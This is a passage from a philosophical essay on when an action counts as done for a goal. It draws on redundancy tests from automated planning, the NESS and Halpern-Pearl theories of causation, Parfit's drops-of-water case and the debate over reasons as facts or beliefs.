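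A referral after an unclear X-ray is for a diagnosis even in the one case in five where the technique finds nothing, because it was the best thing to do when the physician did it. The leave-one-out test couldn't have given this result, because it applies only to sequences that reach the goal. The model also gives the right answer in the either-or version, where we add a scan as quick and reliable as the referral. After an unclear X-ray, each is worth 8.64, so both are optimal and whichever the physician chooses can be for the diagnosis.

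A second opinion on a clear X-ray would be worth having only if the specialist improved the diagnosis enough to make up for the delay. With these numbers, the value of the diagnosis would have to rise from 12 to more than 13⅓.

### Is the referral idle or just slow?

In the table, a referral after a clear X-ray is worth 10.8, well above zero, so it passes the check for redundancy. It is still ruled out because diagnosing at once is worth more, and the whole difference comes from the delay. As Tschantz and colleagues explain, the redundancy clause is there for idle steps after the last reward, such as sending the record once the case is closed.

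The verdict doesn't depend on choosing 0.9, since any discount factor below 1 makes the referral suboptimal. But the verdict seems right for the wrong reason. We objected to the referral because it did nothing for the diagnosis, and we would still object if nobody minded waiting. With a discount factor of 1, which the model doesn't allow, diagnosing at once and referring first would both be worth 12. The redundancy clause wouldn't exclude referring first either. It excludes a course of action only if a shorter one matches it up to the point of stopping, and "take the X-ray, diagnose" is not the beginning of "take the X-ray, send the record, diagnose".

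The earlier report by Tschantz and colleagues had a different clause, under which one course of action was shorter than another if we could obtain it by deleting items from anywhere in the other, including the middle. This is much closer to the leave-one-out test, and it would exclude the referral even without the discount factor.

The difference matters when an idle step takes no extra time. Suppose the hospital's software has a button that files a diagnosis and sends the record to the private practice at the same time. If the X-ray is clear, pressing it is worth 12, the same as filing the diagnosis alone. So pressing the button is optimal and has a positive value, and the model gives us no grounds for saying that sending the record was not for the diagnosis. Kenny's logic failed to rule out the painting in much the same way.

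The leave-one-out test has this problem too if we treat pressing the button as one step, because there is no diagnosis without it. We first have to divide the physician's action into a filing and a sending. Mackie noticed more generally that a set of conditions may contain nothing superfluous when divided one way and something superfluous when divided another. So the test gives an answer only once we have decided what counts as a single step.

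Requiring the best strategy causes a different problem. The physician in the earlier example wants to spare a frightened patient the scanner. If the scan has a 95% chance of success, after an unclear X-ray it is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 12 = 10.26, compared with 8.64 for the referral. The referral is therefore not optimal for treatment, and in the model it does not count as being for the diagnosis, even though the physician couldn't have left it out.

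Tschantz and colleagues do intend the physician to choose the best test. A hospital can reasonably demand this, but it is too strict as an account of acting for a goal. Adding the patient's comfort to the model as a second goal might account for this physician, but not for someone who has one goal, knows of a slightly better means, and settles for one that is good enough.

### Useless steps in computer-made plans

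Researchers in automated planning came to the leave-one-out test because their programs produced plans with useless steps. A planning program takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and *effects*, which hold afterwards.

Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, found some extreme cases of redundancy in plans produced by programs built for speed. On one family of problems, half of the steps in one program's plans were redundant, and on another family, 55% of the steps in a different program's plans were. Most of the steps in that second set of plans therefore did not help to reach the goal, even though the plans succeeded.

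In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, from the early 1990s, the computer scientists Eugene Fink and Qiang Yang distinguish several standards that a plan might meet. The weakest is *backward justification*. To apply it, we start from the goal and find the step that last produced each thing the goal requires. We then do the same for each thing those steps require, and so on. Any step we reach in this way is backward justified.

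Some steps that do nothing useful meet this standard. Suppose you want a cup of hot water and have a kettle of it. You pour some into a cup and then microwave it. Using the microwave is backward justified because it was the last thing to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot. Fink and Yang compare the microwave to a researcher who independently repeats someone else's discovery and usually gets no credit.

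A step is *well-justified* if the plan would no longer reach the goal without it. This is the leave-one-out test, and using the microwave fails it. The strictest standard applies to whole plans. A plan is *perfectly justified* if we can't remove any set of steps and still reach the goal. Fink and Yang introduced this standard because a plan can contain a pointless detour even if every step is well-justified.

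### Unlock, lock, unlock, enter

A person standing outside a locked room unlocks the door, locks it, unlocks it again and enters. Obviously, two of these steps were a waste of effort if the only goal was to get into the room. But no single step is redundant, assuming that one can unlock only a locked door and lock only an unlocked one:

| Steps removed | Steps left | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
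| First unlocking | Lock, unlock, enter | No, the door is already locked |
| Locking | Unlock, unlock, enter | No, the door is already unlocked |
| Second unlocking | Unlock, lock, enter | No, the door is locked |
| Entering | Unlock, lock, unlock | No, the person is still outside |
| First unlocking and locking | Unlock, enter | Yes |
| Locking and second unlocking | Unlock, enter | Yes |

(Fink and Yang's own example has the same form. Someone fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and puts it in a microwave.)

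Dropping the precondition on turning the key would remove the difficulty from this example, but not from every example. Turning a key the wrong way in a real lock usually does no harm, and if it did none here, we could remove the locking by itself. But suppose the door instead has a button that the person can press at any time, which locks the door when it is unlocked and unlocks it when it is locked. The door starts locked, and the person presses the button three times and enters. If we remove any one press, the door ends up locked, and if we remove any two, it ends up unlocked.

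Backward justification doesn't help either, because every step produced something that the next one needed. The first unlocking produced the unlocked door that the locking required. The locking produced the locked door that the second unlocking required, and the second unlocking produced the unlocked door that entering required.

So it isn't enough that a step could not have been left out. The locking passes the leave-one-out test, but the person didn't lock the door in order to get in. The locking was needed only because the person was going to unlock the door again, and they had to unlock it again only because they had locked it.

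If we test groups of steps as well as single ones, we find that we can remove the locking together with either one of the unlockings. Fink and Yang describe a quick method for finding such groups, which they call *greedy justification*. We remove a step, then remove any later steps that have become impossible, and check whether the remaining steps still reach the goal. Which unlocking we call idle depends on the step we remove first. If we remove the first unlocking, the locking becomes impossible and goes too, leaving the second unlocking. If we remove the locking, the second unlocking becomes impossible, leaving the first.

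Nothing else about the sequence settles which unlockings were for entering, because two people can perform the same four steps on the door for different reasons. One person might unlock the door to test a new key, lock it again, and later come back, unlock it and go in. In that case, only the second unlocking was for entering. Another person might unlock the door to go in, remember some shopping in the car, lock up, fetch the shopping, then unlock the door again and go in. In that case, both unlockings were for entering, although the person could have entered with only one.

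### The cost of checking, and what the shortest plan leaves out

Testing groups of steps also takes much more work than testing steps one at a time. A plan with 20 steps has 20 single steps to test but more than a million groups. Fink and Yang report a proof that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is *NP-hard*, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. The leave-one-out test is easy as long as the steps come in a fixed order. Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, studied plans that leave the order of some steps open. They found that even deciding whether a single step can be removed is NP-complete if new ordering constraints may be added to repair the plan afterwards.

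In practice, we can often do much better than these results suggest. Salerno and colleagues turn the search for useless steps into a new planning problem. A program goes through the old plan in order and either performs each step at its usual cost or skips it at no cost. The lowest-cost solution to this problem is the lowest-cost plan that we can get by deleting steps from the old one. They report handling plans of more than 3,000 steps within seconds.

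It's tempting to say that the steps in this cheapest plan are the ones that were really for the goal. A small example of theirs shows why we shouldn't. Theirs uses abstract variables, but we can picture three lamps, all off, and a person who wants them all on:

1. The person turns on the first two lamps with a master switch.
2. The person turns them both off again with the master switch.
3. The person turns on the first lamp with its own switch.
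4. The person turns on the third lamp with its own switch.
5. The person turns on the second lamp with its own switch.

The shortest plan we can get by deleting steps has only two, turning on the master switch and turning on the third lamp. But the person undid the effect of the master switch, and the first two lamps are on because of their own switches. If we counted only the steps in the shortest plan as being for the final result, we would include the master switch and leave out the individual switches for the first two lamps. The shortest plan would have worked, but it isn't how the person actually got the lamps on.

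A plan may be a roundabout way of reaching the goal even if we can't shorten it by deleting steps. Noor and Siddiqui (2026) give an example in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, where a lift takes one passenger up to the third floor and then goes down two floors to collect another. Both downward moves pass the leave-one-out test, because if we remove either one, the lift doesn't reach the second passenger. But if another lift is already waiting on the first floor, we can use it for the second passenger, and the first lift doesn't need to move down. A step can be non-redundant just because the agent chose a poor plan, and it can still be for the goal.

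The meaning of leaving out a step is less clear when the agent has a strategy instead of a fixed sequence, as the physician does in Tschantz and colleagues' model. If a strategy has no action for some situation, the agent gets stuck there, so every action looks indispensable. In *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati suggest looking at every course of events in which the strategy reaches the goal from that situation. An action is required if deleting it from any of these would leave a sequence that couldn't work.

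Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a planner's instruction to order doughnuts before leaving for the office. Although the order looks pointless, it is required if each of its possible outcomes supplies something that a later step needs. This standard is demanding, and they note that a strategy can reach its goal without containing any required actions. They mention a weaker standard, under which an action need only be required in some of the successful courses of events, but leave it for future work. The weaker standard seems closer to what we want from an account of purpose, since people take many precautions that matter only occasionally.

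### Landmarks

Few steps are strictly necessary, but some facts are. In automated planning, a *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If a room's only door is locked, then "the door is unlocked" is a landmark for getting in. Someone could use a key, pick the lock or call the caretaker. None of these steps is necessary, but each leads to the door being unlocked, which is.

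Landmarks give us a better version of the reply that "one or the other was necessary". The trouble with that reply was that "refer or scan" is not one of the physician's steps. But if the X-ray is unclear, the physician can't reach a diagnosis without some result that reveals the problem, and either the referral or the scan could provide one. So we can say that the referral was for something the diagnosis needed, even though the physician could have reached the diagnosis without the referral.

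This doesn't work for every goal. We can cool a room by opening a window or by turning on the air conditioning, and the only relevant fact common to both plans may be that the room gets cooler, which is the goal itself. Yet opening the window is still for cooling the room. We also can't use landmarks to separate useful steps from idle ones within a plan, since both unlockings produced an unlocked door.

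Showing that a fact is not a landmark is also much easier than showing that it is. A single plan that reaches the goal without the fact rules it out, whereas confirming a landmark means showing that no such plan exists. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *ACPBench* that checking whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. There are quicker methods, but they find only some of the landmarks.

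Salerno and colleagues narrow the question to a particular plan and the working plans we can get from it by deleting steps. A *plan action landmark* is a step that appears in all of these plans, while an *always redundant* step appears in none of the perfectly justified ones. In the door example, entering is a plan action landmark and locking is always redundant. The two unlockings are neither, because each appears in only one of the two shortest plans. Salerno and colleagues observe that a step may be redundant only because another step does the same job, in which case it stops being redundant once we remove the other step.

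## What if two steps would each have been enough?

In the double-test version, the physician makes the referral and orders the scan, and either alone would have led to a diagnosis. Both steps therefore fail the leave-one-out test. If a step had to pass that test to be for the goal, neither step would be for the diagnosis. But in the either-or version, the physician makes the same referral without ordering a scan, and the referral is for the diagnosis. It would be strange if also ordering a scan changed that.

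Testing the steps as a group shows only that the physician couldn't have dropped both. If we look for the shortest plan that works, we keep one and drop the other, and it makes no difference which. The same was true when the door was unlocked twice.

The diagnosis is *overdetermined*, meaning that two or more causes were present and each was enough by itself. Overdetermined outcomes are a standard problem for theories of causation, and some of the solutions also apply to the physician's case.

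### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree, either of which would have been enough on its own. Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the defendant's act. The forest would have burned without the match, and also without the lightning, so by this "but-for" test neither caused the fire.

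The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a test that avoids this result. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright drew on their work and Mackie's to propose a largely identical test in 1985. Under Wright's *NESS* test, a cause is a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that were actually present.

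Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, illustrates the test with a measure that needs three votes and gets four, from A, B, C and D. No single vote was necessary. But A, B and C were enough by themselves, and without A's vote, B and C would not have been. So A's vote was a cause of the measure's passing, and by the same reasoning so were the others. (Katz calls A's vote a necessary part of the full set of four, which isn't quite right, since the other three would have been enough. We have to look at a set of three.)

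To apply NESS to the physician, we first set aside the scan. The X-ray and the referral together are enough for a diagnosis, and the X-ray alone isn't, so the referral counts as a cause. If we set aside the referral instead, the scan counts as a cause too. Unlike the leave-one-out test, NESS allows us to ignore some of what the physician did before we remove the step we're testing.

Repainting the waiting room still doesn't count. Katz worries that three votes plus somebody kicking a rock is also a sufficient set, and that the kick is a necessary element of *that* set. But the three votes would have been sufficient without the kick. Wright makes this clear in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* by requiring that a cause be necessary for the set's *sufficiency*.

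We can also deal with the person who unlocked the door, locked it, unlocked it again and went in. If we allow any sufficient set, the locking counts as a cause, because the full four-step sequence doesn't work without it. If we allow only sets with no smaller sufficient part, we are left with "first unlocking, enter" and "second unlocking, enter". Each unlocking belongs to one of these sets, and the locking belongs to neither.

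### When one step gets in first

The three-lamp case is harder because turning on the master switch passes the NESS test, even in its stricter form, though the switch was contributing nothing by the end. Turning on the master switch and then the third lamp would have been enough to light all three lamps, and neither step would have been enough alone. But the person had turned the master switch off again.

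A similar difficulty arises when one sufficient cause takes effect before another can, which philosophers call *pre-emption*. In an example Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Suppose, likewise, that the private practice reports on Tuesday, the physician makes the diagnosis from its report, and the scan results arrive on Thursday. The scan would have been enough for a diagnosis, but the physician had already made one without it.

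The clear X-ray version has the same structure. The practice could have read the X-ray even if the physician couldn't, so the referral belongs to a set of steps that would have been enough. If the physician had already made the diagnosis when the report came back, the referral contributed nothing. Tschantz and colleagues' verdict on that referral is therefore right, but because the physician's diagnosis came first, not because the referral was redundant.

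Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, points out that Wright doesn't count a poisoner as the cause of a death if someone shoots the victim before the poison takes effect. But to apply NESS this way, we must first decide whether the two causes overlapped or one pre-empted the other. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, argue that if "sufficient" means only that the outcome follows by the laws of nature, the test can't explain every case of pre-emption. If it means *causally* sufficient, we risk explaining causation in terms of itself. Wright accepts the causal reading in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*.

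Circularity is a serious defect in a definition of causation. It matters less here, because we aren't defining causation, and the hospital's file may well show which report the physician used.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, take a different approach, in which variables and equations represent the situation. Let R = 1 if the physician makes the referral, S = 1 if the physician orders the scan, and D = 1 if there is a diagnosis. In the double-test version, D = 1 whenever R = 1 or S = 1. Roughly, a set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if:

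1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if those facts had been different, perhaps with some other variables held at particular values;
3. no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes from a cause any events that contributed nothing to the effect. Without it, Halpern says, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

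The definition has gone through three versions, which differ in their second condition. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, we may give other variables values they didn't actually have, within limits. We can suppose that the physician ordered no scan, so S = 0. Then there is a diagnosis if and only if the physician makes the referral, so the referral is a cause. By the same reasoning, the scan is a cause too.

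In the 2015 version, we may hold other variables only at their *actual* values. The physician did order the scan, so S stays at 1, and changing R makes no difference to D. The diagnosis is lost only if we change both R and S. The cause is therefore the referral *and* the scan together, and each is only *part* of it. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition. A step has contributed to the goal if it is part of a cause.

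To handle pre-emption, we add variables for what happened along the way. Suppose the physician uses the scan results only if there is no report from the practice. On Tuesday the physician used the report and not the scan. If we hold fixed that the physician didn't use the scan and take away the referral, there is no diagnosis, so the referral was a cause. We can't hold anything similar fixed to make the diagnosis depend on the scan.

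Parts of a cause can also vary in size. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives the lightning and the arsonist each a "responsibility" of ½ for the forest fire, because preventing it would have required two changes. In Katz's example, two voters would have had to stay at home, so each of the four votes also gets ½. If a candidate wins a seat by 30,000 votes to 10,000, even a tie would require 20,000 of the candidate's supporters to stay at home, so each vote gets 1/20,000.

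The result can also depend on how much detail we include when we describe the outcome. Halpern adds variables for whether the forest burned because of the match alone, the lightning alone or both. If we hold the first two variables at their actual value, which is false, then removing either the match or the lightning also removes the fire, so each becomes a full cause. Similarly, if a physician wants a diagnosis that two independent methods support, neither test is redundant.

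### Back-ups that never come into play

Suppose the physician makes the referral and also books a scan for Friday, in case the practice finds nothing. The practice reports on Tuesday, and the physician cancels the scan. Halpern gives an example in which one person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire it, while a third person loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition made the first person's loading a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third hadn't. The two later versions don't count that loading as a cause. Similarly, the account in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) is meant to count a poisoning as the cause of a death, but not a back-up that was standing ready.

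So the booking did not help to cause the diagnosis. But the physician still made it for the diagnosis, because back-ups are meant to guard against failure. Suppose we replaced the leave-one-out test with NESS or Halpern's definition and said that a step is for a goal only if it helps to cause that goal. We would then get the double-test version right, but we would wrongly exclude every back-up that turns out not to be needed.

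In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. The assassin has had a change of heart and left out the poison, and the intended victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, though on the 2015 definition it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Whether or not the antidote was a cause, the bodyguard put it there to keep the victim alive.

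In another variant, the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Now the antidote passes the leave-one-out test, because the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. The antidote is a cause of the survival under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition. But if the bodyguard arranged this with the assassin, the antidote was for the bodyguard's reputation, and the victim would have been safer if nothing had been added to the coffee.

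### Redundant beforehand, or only afterwards

Fumerton and Kress also object that NESS assumes a deterministic world. If a medical test sometimes finds nothing, ordering it isn't strictly sufficient for a diagnosis. This matters when judging what a step is for, because the physician has to act before the results are in.

Suppose the referral and the scan each succeed with probability 0.8, independently of each other, and the physician orders both.

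| What happens | Probability | What turns out to be redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.64 | Either one, but not both |
| Only the referral succeeds | 0.16 | The scan |
| Only the scan succeeds | 0.16 | The referral |
| Neither succeeds | 0.04 | There is no diagnosis, so the test doesn't apply |

The chance of a diagnosis is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96, compared with 0.8 for one test alone, so ordering the second test raises the chance by 0.16. In hindsight, the scan is redundant whenever the referral succeeds, which is four times out of five. If both succeeded, an auditor who reads the patient's file will find that the diagnosis didn't need the scan, but that is no evidence that the physician ordered it for some other purpose.

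According to Katz, the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin call an act *potentially essential* to an outcome if the act would have been needed in some of the ways the outcome might have come about. Each test is potentially essential, because the other might have failed.

The 0.16 is correct only if the tests fail independently. If both fail on exactly the same patients, because neither can detect a certain kind of damage, the chance of a diagnosis stays at 0.8 and the second test adds nothing. A physician who knew this would need another reason for ordering both.

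The physician could also have made the referral, waited, and ordered the scan only if the practice found nothing. That gives the same 0.96 chance of a diagnosis and usually saves a scan, but it takes longer if the referral fails. In Tschantz and colleagues' model, we took a diagnosis to be worth 12 and each step of delay to multiply its value by 0.9. If the X-ray is unclear, the referral alone is worth 8.64. Adding the scan only if the referral fails is worth about 10.2, and ordering both at once, which we can treat as a single action, is worth about 10.4. If speed matters even slightly and a scan costs nothing, as in the model, the physician should order both at once.

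### Drops of water

In these examples the agent thinks the step might be needed, but people also take steps they believe will change nothing. The best-known example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in the desert, and another ten thousand each have a pint of water. They can pour their water into a cart that will take it to the thirsty people, who will share it equally. If everyone pours, the suffering ends. But one pint gives each thirsty person only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little to affect how anyone feels, so it is unclear what the point of pouring is.

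The philosopher Julia Nefsky answered in 2017 that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, quotes the account. Suppose that your doing X could be part of what causes Y. Nefsky counts your act as non-superfluous, and so as one that could help, if and only if three conditions hold when you act:

1. Y might happen.
2. Y might not happen.
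3. If Y doesn't happen, a shortage of acts of X-ing might be at least part of the reason.

Pouring a pint meets all three conditions, because the thirsty might go on suffering for lack of water. Whether it actually helps depends on what happens next. Asker (2023) explains in *The problem of collective impact* that an act doesn't help if the outcome never occurs or if the act plays no part in causing it.

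Nefsky doesn't think that every causal contribution helps. Suppose a driver has paid for parking until six, after which it is free, and knowingly puts more money in the meter. A police officer sees time left on the meter and doesn't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason there is no ticket, but a shortage of money in the meter could never have led to one, so the payment was superfluous. Asker adds the example of a sinking ship whose passengers bail out water with buckets. They save the ship if they bail fast enough, but if they didn't, infallible pumps would start just in time. Each bucketful is therefore superfluous, even though the passengers cause the rescue.

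In a safe seat, one candidate is almost certain to win, but that candidate could still lose for lack of votes, so a vote for them meets Nefsky's conditions. She suggests that the reason to act is weaker the further the chances are from 50–50, so a voter has less reason to vote in a safe seat than in a close one. Even in a close race, a vote is far more likely to help, on her account, than to make a difference. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, imagine a US presidential election that either candidate is equally likely to win. The chance that one vote will decide it might be 1 in 60 million, while on Nefsky's account the chance that a vote for one of the candidates will help to elect that candidate is 50%.

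### Objections to helping without making a difference

Fanciullo replaces the other people who have water with a single machine, which will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Pouring in your pint seems pointless, because it won't matter if the machine releases its water and will be far too little if it doesn't. Yet the account seems to imply that you could help, since the thirsty might go on suffering for lack of water.

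A defender could reply that machines don't act, so a lack of *acts* of pouring couldn't be why the suffering continues. Fanciullo answers by imagining 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as each person in Parfit's example is to pour one. It is hard to believe that your pint could help alongside 9,999 people but not alongside 9,999 equally reliable machines. He then imagines people who don't intend to give any water but are standing on a slippery floor, and will probably fall and spill their pints into the cart. Fanciullo counts these accidental spills as acts, so the account would give you as much reason to pour as in Parfit's example. He finds that implausible and suspects that our reason to contribute depends on what the others intend.

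Intuitions about spilled water may not settle much, but Nye and colleagues give a similar case without machines. You can help to organize a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers, and three of your colleagues will all come forward if a childcare bill passes, but none of them will if it fails. The night shift needs four, and you have a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join you. Your help on the day shift will be either unnecessary or not enough, while on the night shift it has a 50% chance of being decisive, so clearly you should choose the night shift. But the day shift might also fail to organize because it has too few organizers, so your help there meets Nefsky's conditions, and both outcomes are equally uncertain. This case seems to me more damaging than the one with the single machine, because the others in it are people who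 act on purpose.

Asker's objection is about what counts as "X-ing". Nefsky has criticized rival theories for not explaining why people should do the specific kind of act that would end the suffering if enough of them did it. Asker calls this requirement *connectedness* and argues that Nefsky's own account doesn't meet it. If X-ing is "pouring in water", then pouring in one drop counts too, and ten thousand single drops would be useless. If each amount is a separate kind of act, we have to say which amounts are large enough, and there may be no principled place to draw the line.

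Asker concedes that saying larger contributions give stronger reasons goes a long way towards solving the problem. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, likewise accepts that there could be some reason to add a single molecule, provided the reason to add a pint is much stronger. But size isn't always a good guide. In an example from that paper, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10, and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, but the quarter buys nothing whatever the others do. Nye and colleagues point out that a second and third quarter would be just as useless, while a fourth would make up the dollar needed for another bar.

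### Counting only the expected difference

Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of our reasons should depend on the chance of making a difference multiplied by the size of the difference. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks holds that people have a duty to contribute only if they have a good enough prospect of helping and their contribution raises the probability of success to an appropriate extent.

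If only expected differences count, we need some other reason to pour the pint. Barnett argues in *No Free Lunch* that the drops do make a difference. Imagine 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom proposes to go to the top while everyone else moves down a step. The others would each lose one drop. If a drop can't affect anyone's suffering, they would be no worse off and the traveller from the bottom would be much better off, so the move would reduce the total suffering. But there would still be one traveller on each step, with the same canteens, so nothing seems to have improved.

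If we keep repeating the move, everyone is back on their original step after 10,000 moves, although each move was supposed to leave less suffering than the one before. That is impossible, so a drop must sometimes matter.

The argument doesn't show which drops matter, but a person holding a pint doesn't need to know. If ten thousand pints together relieve ten thousand people, each pint does on average as much good as relieving one person completely. If Barnett is right, the agent in Parfit's example can't know that the step will change nothing.

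Chappell (2015), in *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, considers a case in which the agent knows that her contribution is unnecessary. A demon will destroy the world unless at least fifty people vote against it, and will torture one puppy for each person who does. You can see that fifty people have already voted against it. Another vote would contribute to saving the world, in the sense in which every vote for a winner contributes, but you plainly shouldn't cast it. Chappell thinks you shouldn't cast it even if voting meant losing only a lollipop, and concludes that an unnecessary contribution has almost no value in itself.

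This is a good argument against the view that any causal contribution to a good outcome is worth making, but not against Nefsky, who also counts the fifty-first vote as superfluous because the world is already safe. The two sides disagree about cases like the day shift, where the outcome is still open but your own contribution can't affect it. In those cases, I think the defenders of expected difference have the better argument.

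### Having a reason and acting for the goal

This debate is about whether there is *good reason* to pour the water or cast the vote. Whether someone who does so acts *for the goal* is a separate question, which we can often answer without settling the debate.

Nefsky, in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, describes people who vote for Hillary Clinton because they want her to beat Donald Trump. They think of their vote as making some small progress towards that, without considering that it might decide the election. If Nefsky's critics are right that there is no progress without a chance of making a difference, these voters would be mistaken about what their votes can do, but they would still be voting to get Clinton elected. The president who launches a missile to cure a headache has a far worse reason and still acts for a goal.

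Nefsky notes that if someone points out that one vote won't change the result, such a voter is likely to offer another justification, such as expressing support or doing a citizen's duty. That may be a second motive, or one the voter has just thought of, so it doesn't show that electing Clinton was never the goal.

Conversely, a step can help achieve a goal, and there can be a good reason to take it, without the step being for that goal. If Fanciullo's reluctant crowd slips and fills the cart, their water relieves the thirsty as well as anyone else's would, but none of them spilled it for that purpose. Similarly, someone who pours in a pint to lighten a rucksack isn't pouring it for the thirsty, however strong the reasons to help them.

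It is harder to act for a goal while believing that the step does nothing towards it. If the passer-by knows that the quarter can't buy any food and puts it in anyway, it is hard to describe this as an attempt to feed the hikers. It could be a gesture of solidarity or a way of joining in. Anscombe's condition doesn't rule out describing it as an attempt to feed them, since the passer-by needn't think that adding the quarter will *prevent* the hikers from eating. We seem to need a further condition, that the agent thinks the step does, or at least might do, something towards the goal.

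The philosopher Christopher Kutz has suggested that people who pour in their pints are intentionally doing their part in a joint project. Nefsky replies that if I am wondering whether my pint is any use, I am also wondering whether pouring it would count as doing my part. Her point is about reasons, but it also applies to intentions. I can pour my pint as my part in relieving the thirsty if I think it might help them. If I am convinced that it can't, I may still pour it, but my goal is then to show solidarity with the others who are pouring, rather than to relieve the thirsty.

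A physician can order two tests to reach a diagnosis when either might fail, even if both turn out to succeed. But if the physician has already made a referral that they know is certain to succeed, "to reach a diagnosis" no longer explains why they also order a scan. If they make the referral and order the scan at the same time, knowing that neither can fail, one of the two is unnecessary, and there may be no fact about which one.

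## Does the answer depend on the facts or on what the agent believed and planned?

A second test can be for a diagnosis if the physician thinks the first might fail, even if the first was certain to succeed. This suggests that what a step is for depends on the agent's perspective. Some philosophers think it depends on the facts instead. Those who think it depends on the agent's perspective disagree about whether beliefs or plans matter.

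### Whether it helped, and whether the physician thought so

These are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | The physician thinks the referral will help | The physician doesn't think so |
|---|---|---|
| It helps | The X-ray is unclear, and the practice finds the problem | The physician thinks the technique is worthless and refers for the fee, but the practice finds the problem |
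| It doesn't help | The X-ray is clear, but the physician overlooks this | The physician knows that the X-ray has settled the matter and sends the record from habit |

Only the two referrals in the first column seem to be for a diagnosis. A referral that fails belongs in the bottom left. It may have had a good chance of succeeding, whereas referring a clear X-ray could never have added anything, but both referrals were for a diagnosis.

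The first column isn't quite reliable, however. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, describes someone whose dirty dishes are a health hazard. He knows this and intends to remove the hazard. But someone else, upset by the hazard, threatens to kill him unless he washes the dishes, and he washes them to avoid being killed. He isn't washing them to remove the hazard, even though he wants it gone and knows that washing them will remove it.

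### Reasons as facts

Stout holds the first position, that the answer depends on the facts. If Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it, his reason seems to be a fact about his money. Most philosophers would say his real reason was that he *thought* he couldn't afford it. Stout calls this move the "internalist shift" and rejects it. He argues that a belief can excuse an action, but only a fact can justify it. On his account, an action has a goal when it results from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively rational. We then work out what agents believe from what they do and would do.

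Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, calls philosophers like Stout *Teleologists* and their opponents *Mentalists*. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. His reason might be that she likes lilies, or that she likes being given flowers of any kind. A Mentalist thinks this depends on which belief he acts on, while a Teleologist thinks it depends on what has to be true for the gift to work in the normal way. For Ruth Millikan, another Teleologist, the answer depends on what happened in the past. If earlier gifts of lilies cheered people up because they liked lilies, and Ashwin buys lilies now because of those successes, then his reason is that Sarah likes them.

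The obvious objection is that people act on false beliefs. The physician who overlooks a clear X-ray can't be responding to the fact that it is unclear, because it isn't. Since a belief would explain the referral just as well if it were true, one might conclude that beliefs are always the basic explanation. Stout replies that this assumes an action can have only one basic explanation. He accepts that the physician has a false belief, but thinks that having that belief consists in responding to *other* facts in the way that would make sense if it were true. For example, the physician chooses a practice that really can read X-rays and waits for its report.

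A superstitious gambler who blows on the dice to get a six is a harder case. Blowing has no tendency to produce sixes and has never produced one, so neither Stout's facts nor Millikan's history seems to supply a reason. Stout could say that the gambler generally behaves as if blowing worked, for instance by blowing only when a six would win. That is a plausible account of believing that blowing helps. But then the blowing counts as being for a six without having any real tendency to produce one, and the first position was supposed to require such a tendency.

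Butterfill points out that Teleologists and Mentalists could agree in every case about which considerations explain an action and still disagree about why those considerations explain it. So even if Stout is right about what beliefs are, we still have to ask what the gambler thought blowing on the dice would do to find out whether the gambler did it to get a six.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

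Davidson defended the second position in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He wrote that people who act for a reason have some favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that what they are doing is of that kind. The attitude can be a sense of duty or a passing whim, and the belief can be false. Davidson called the pair the *primary reason* and argued that it causes the action.

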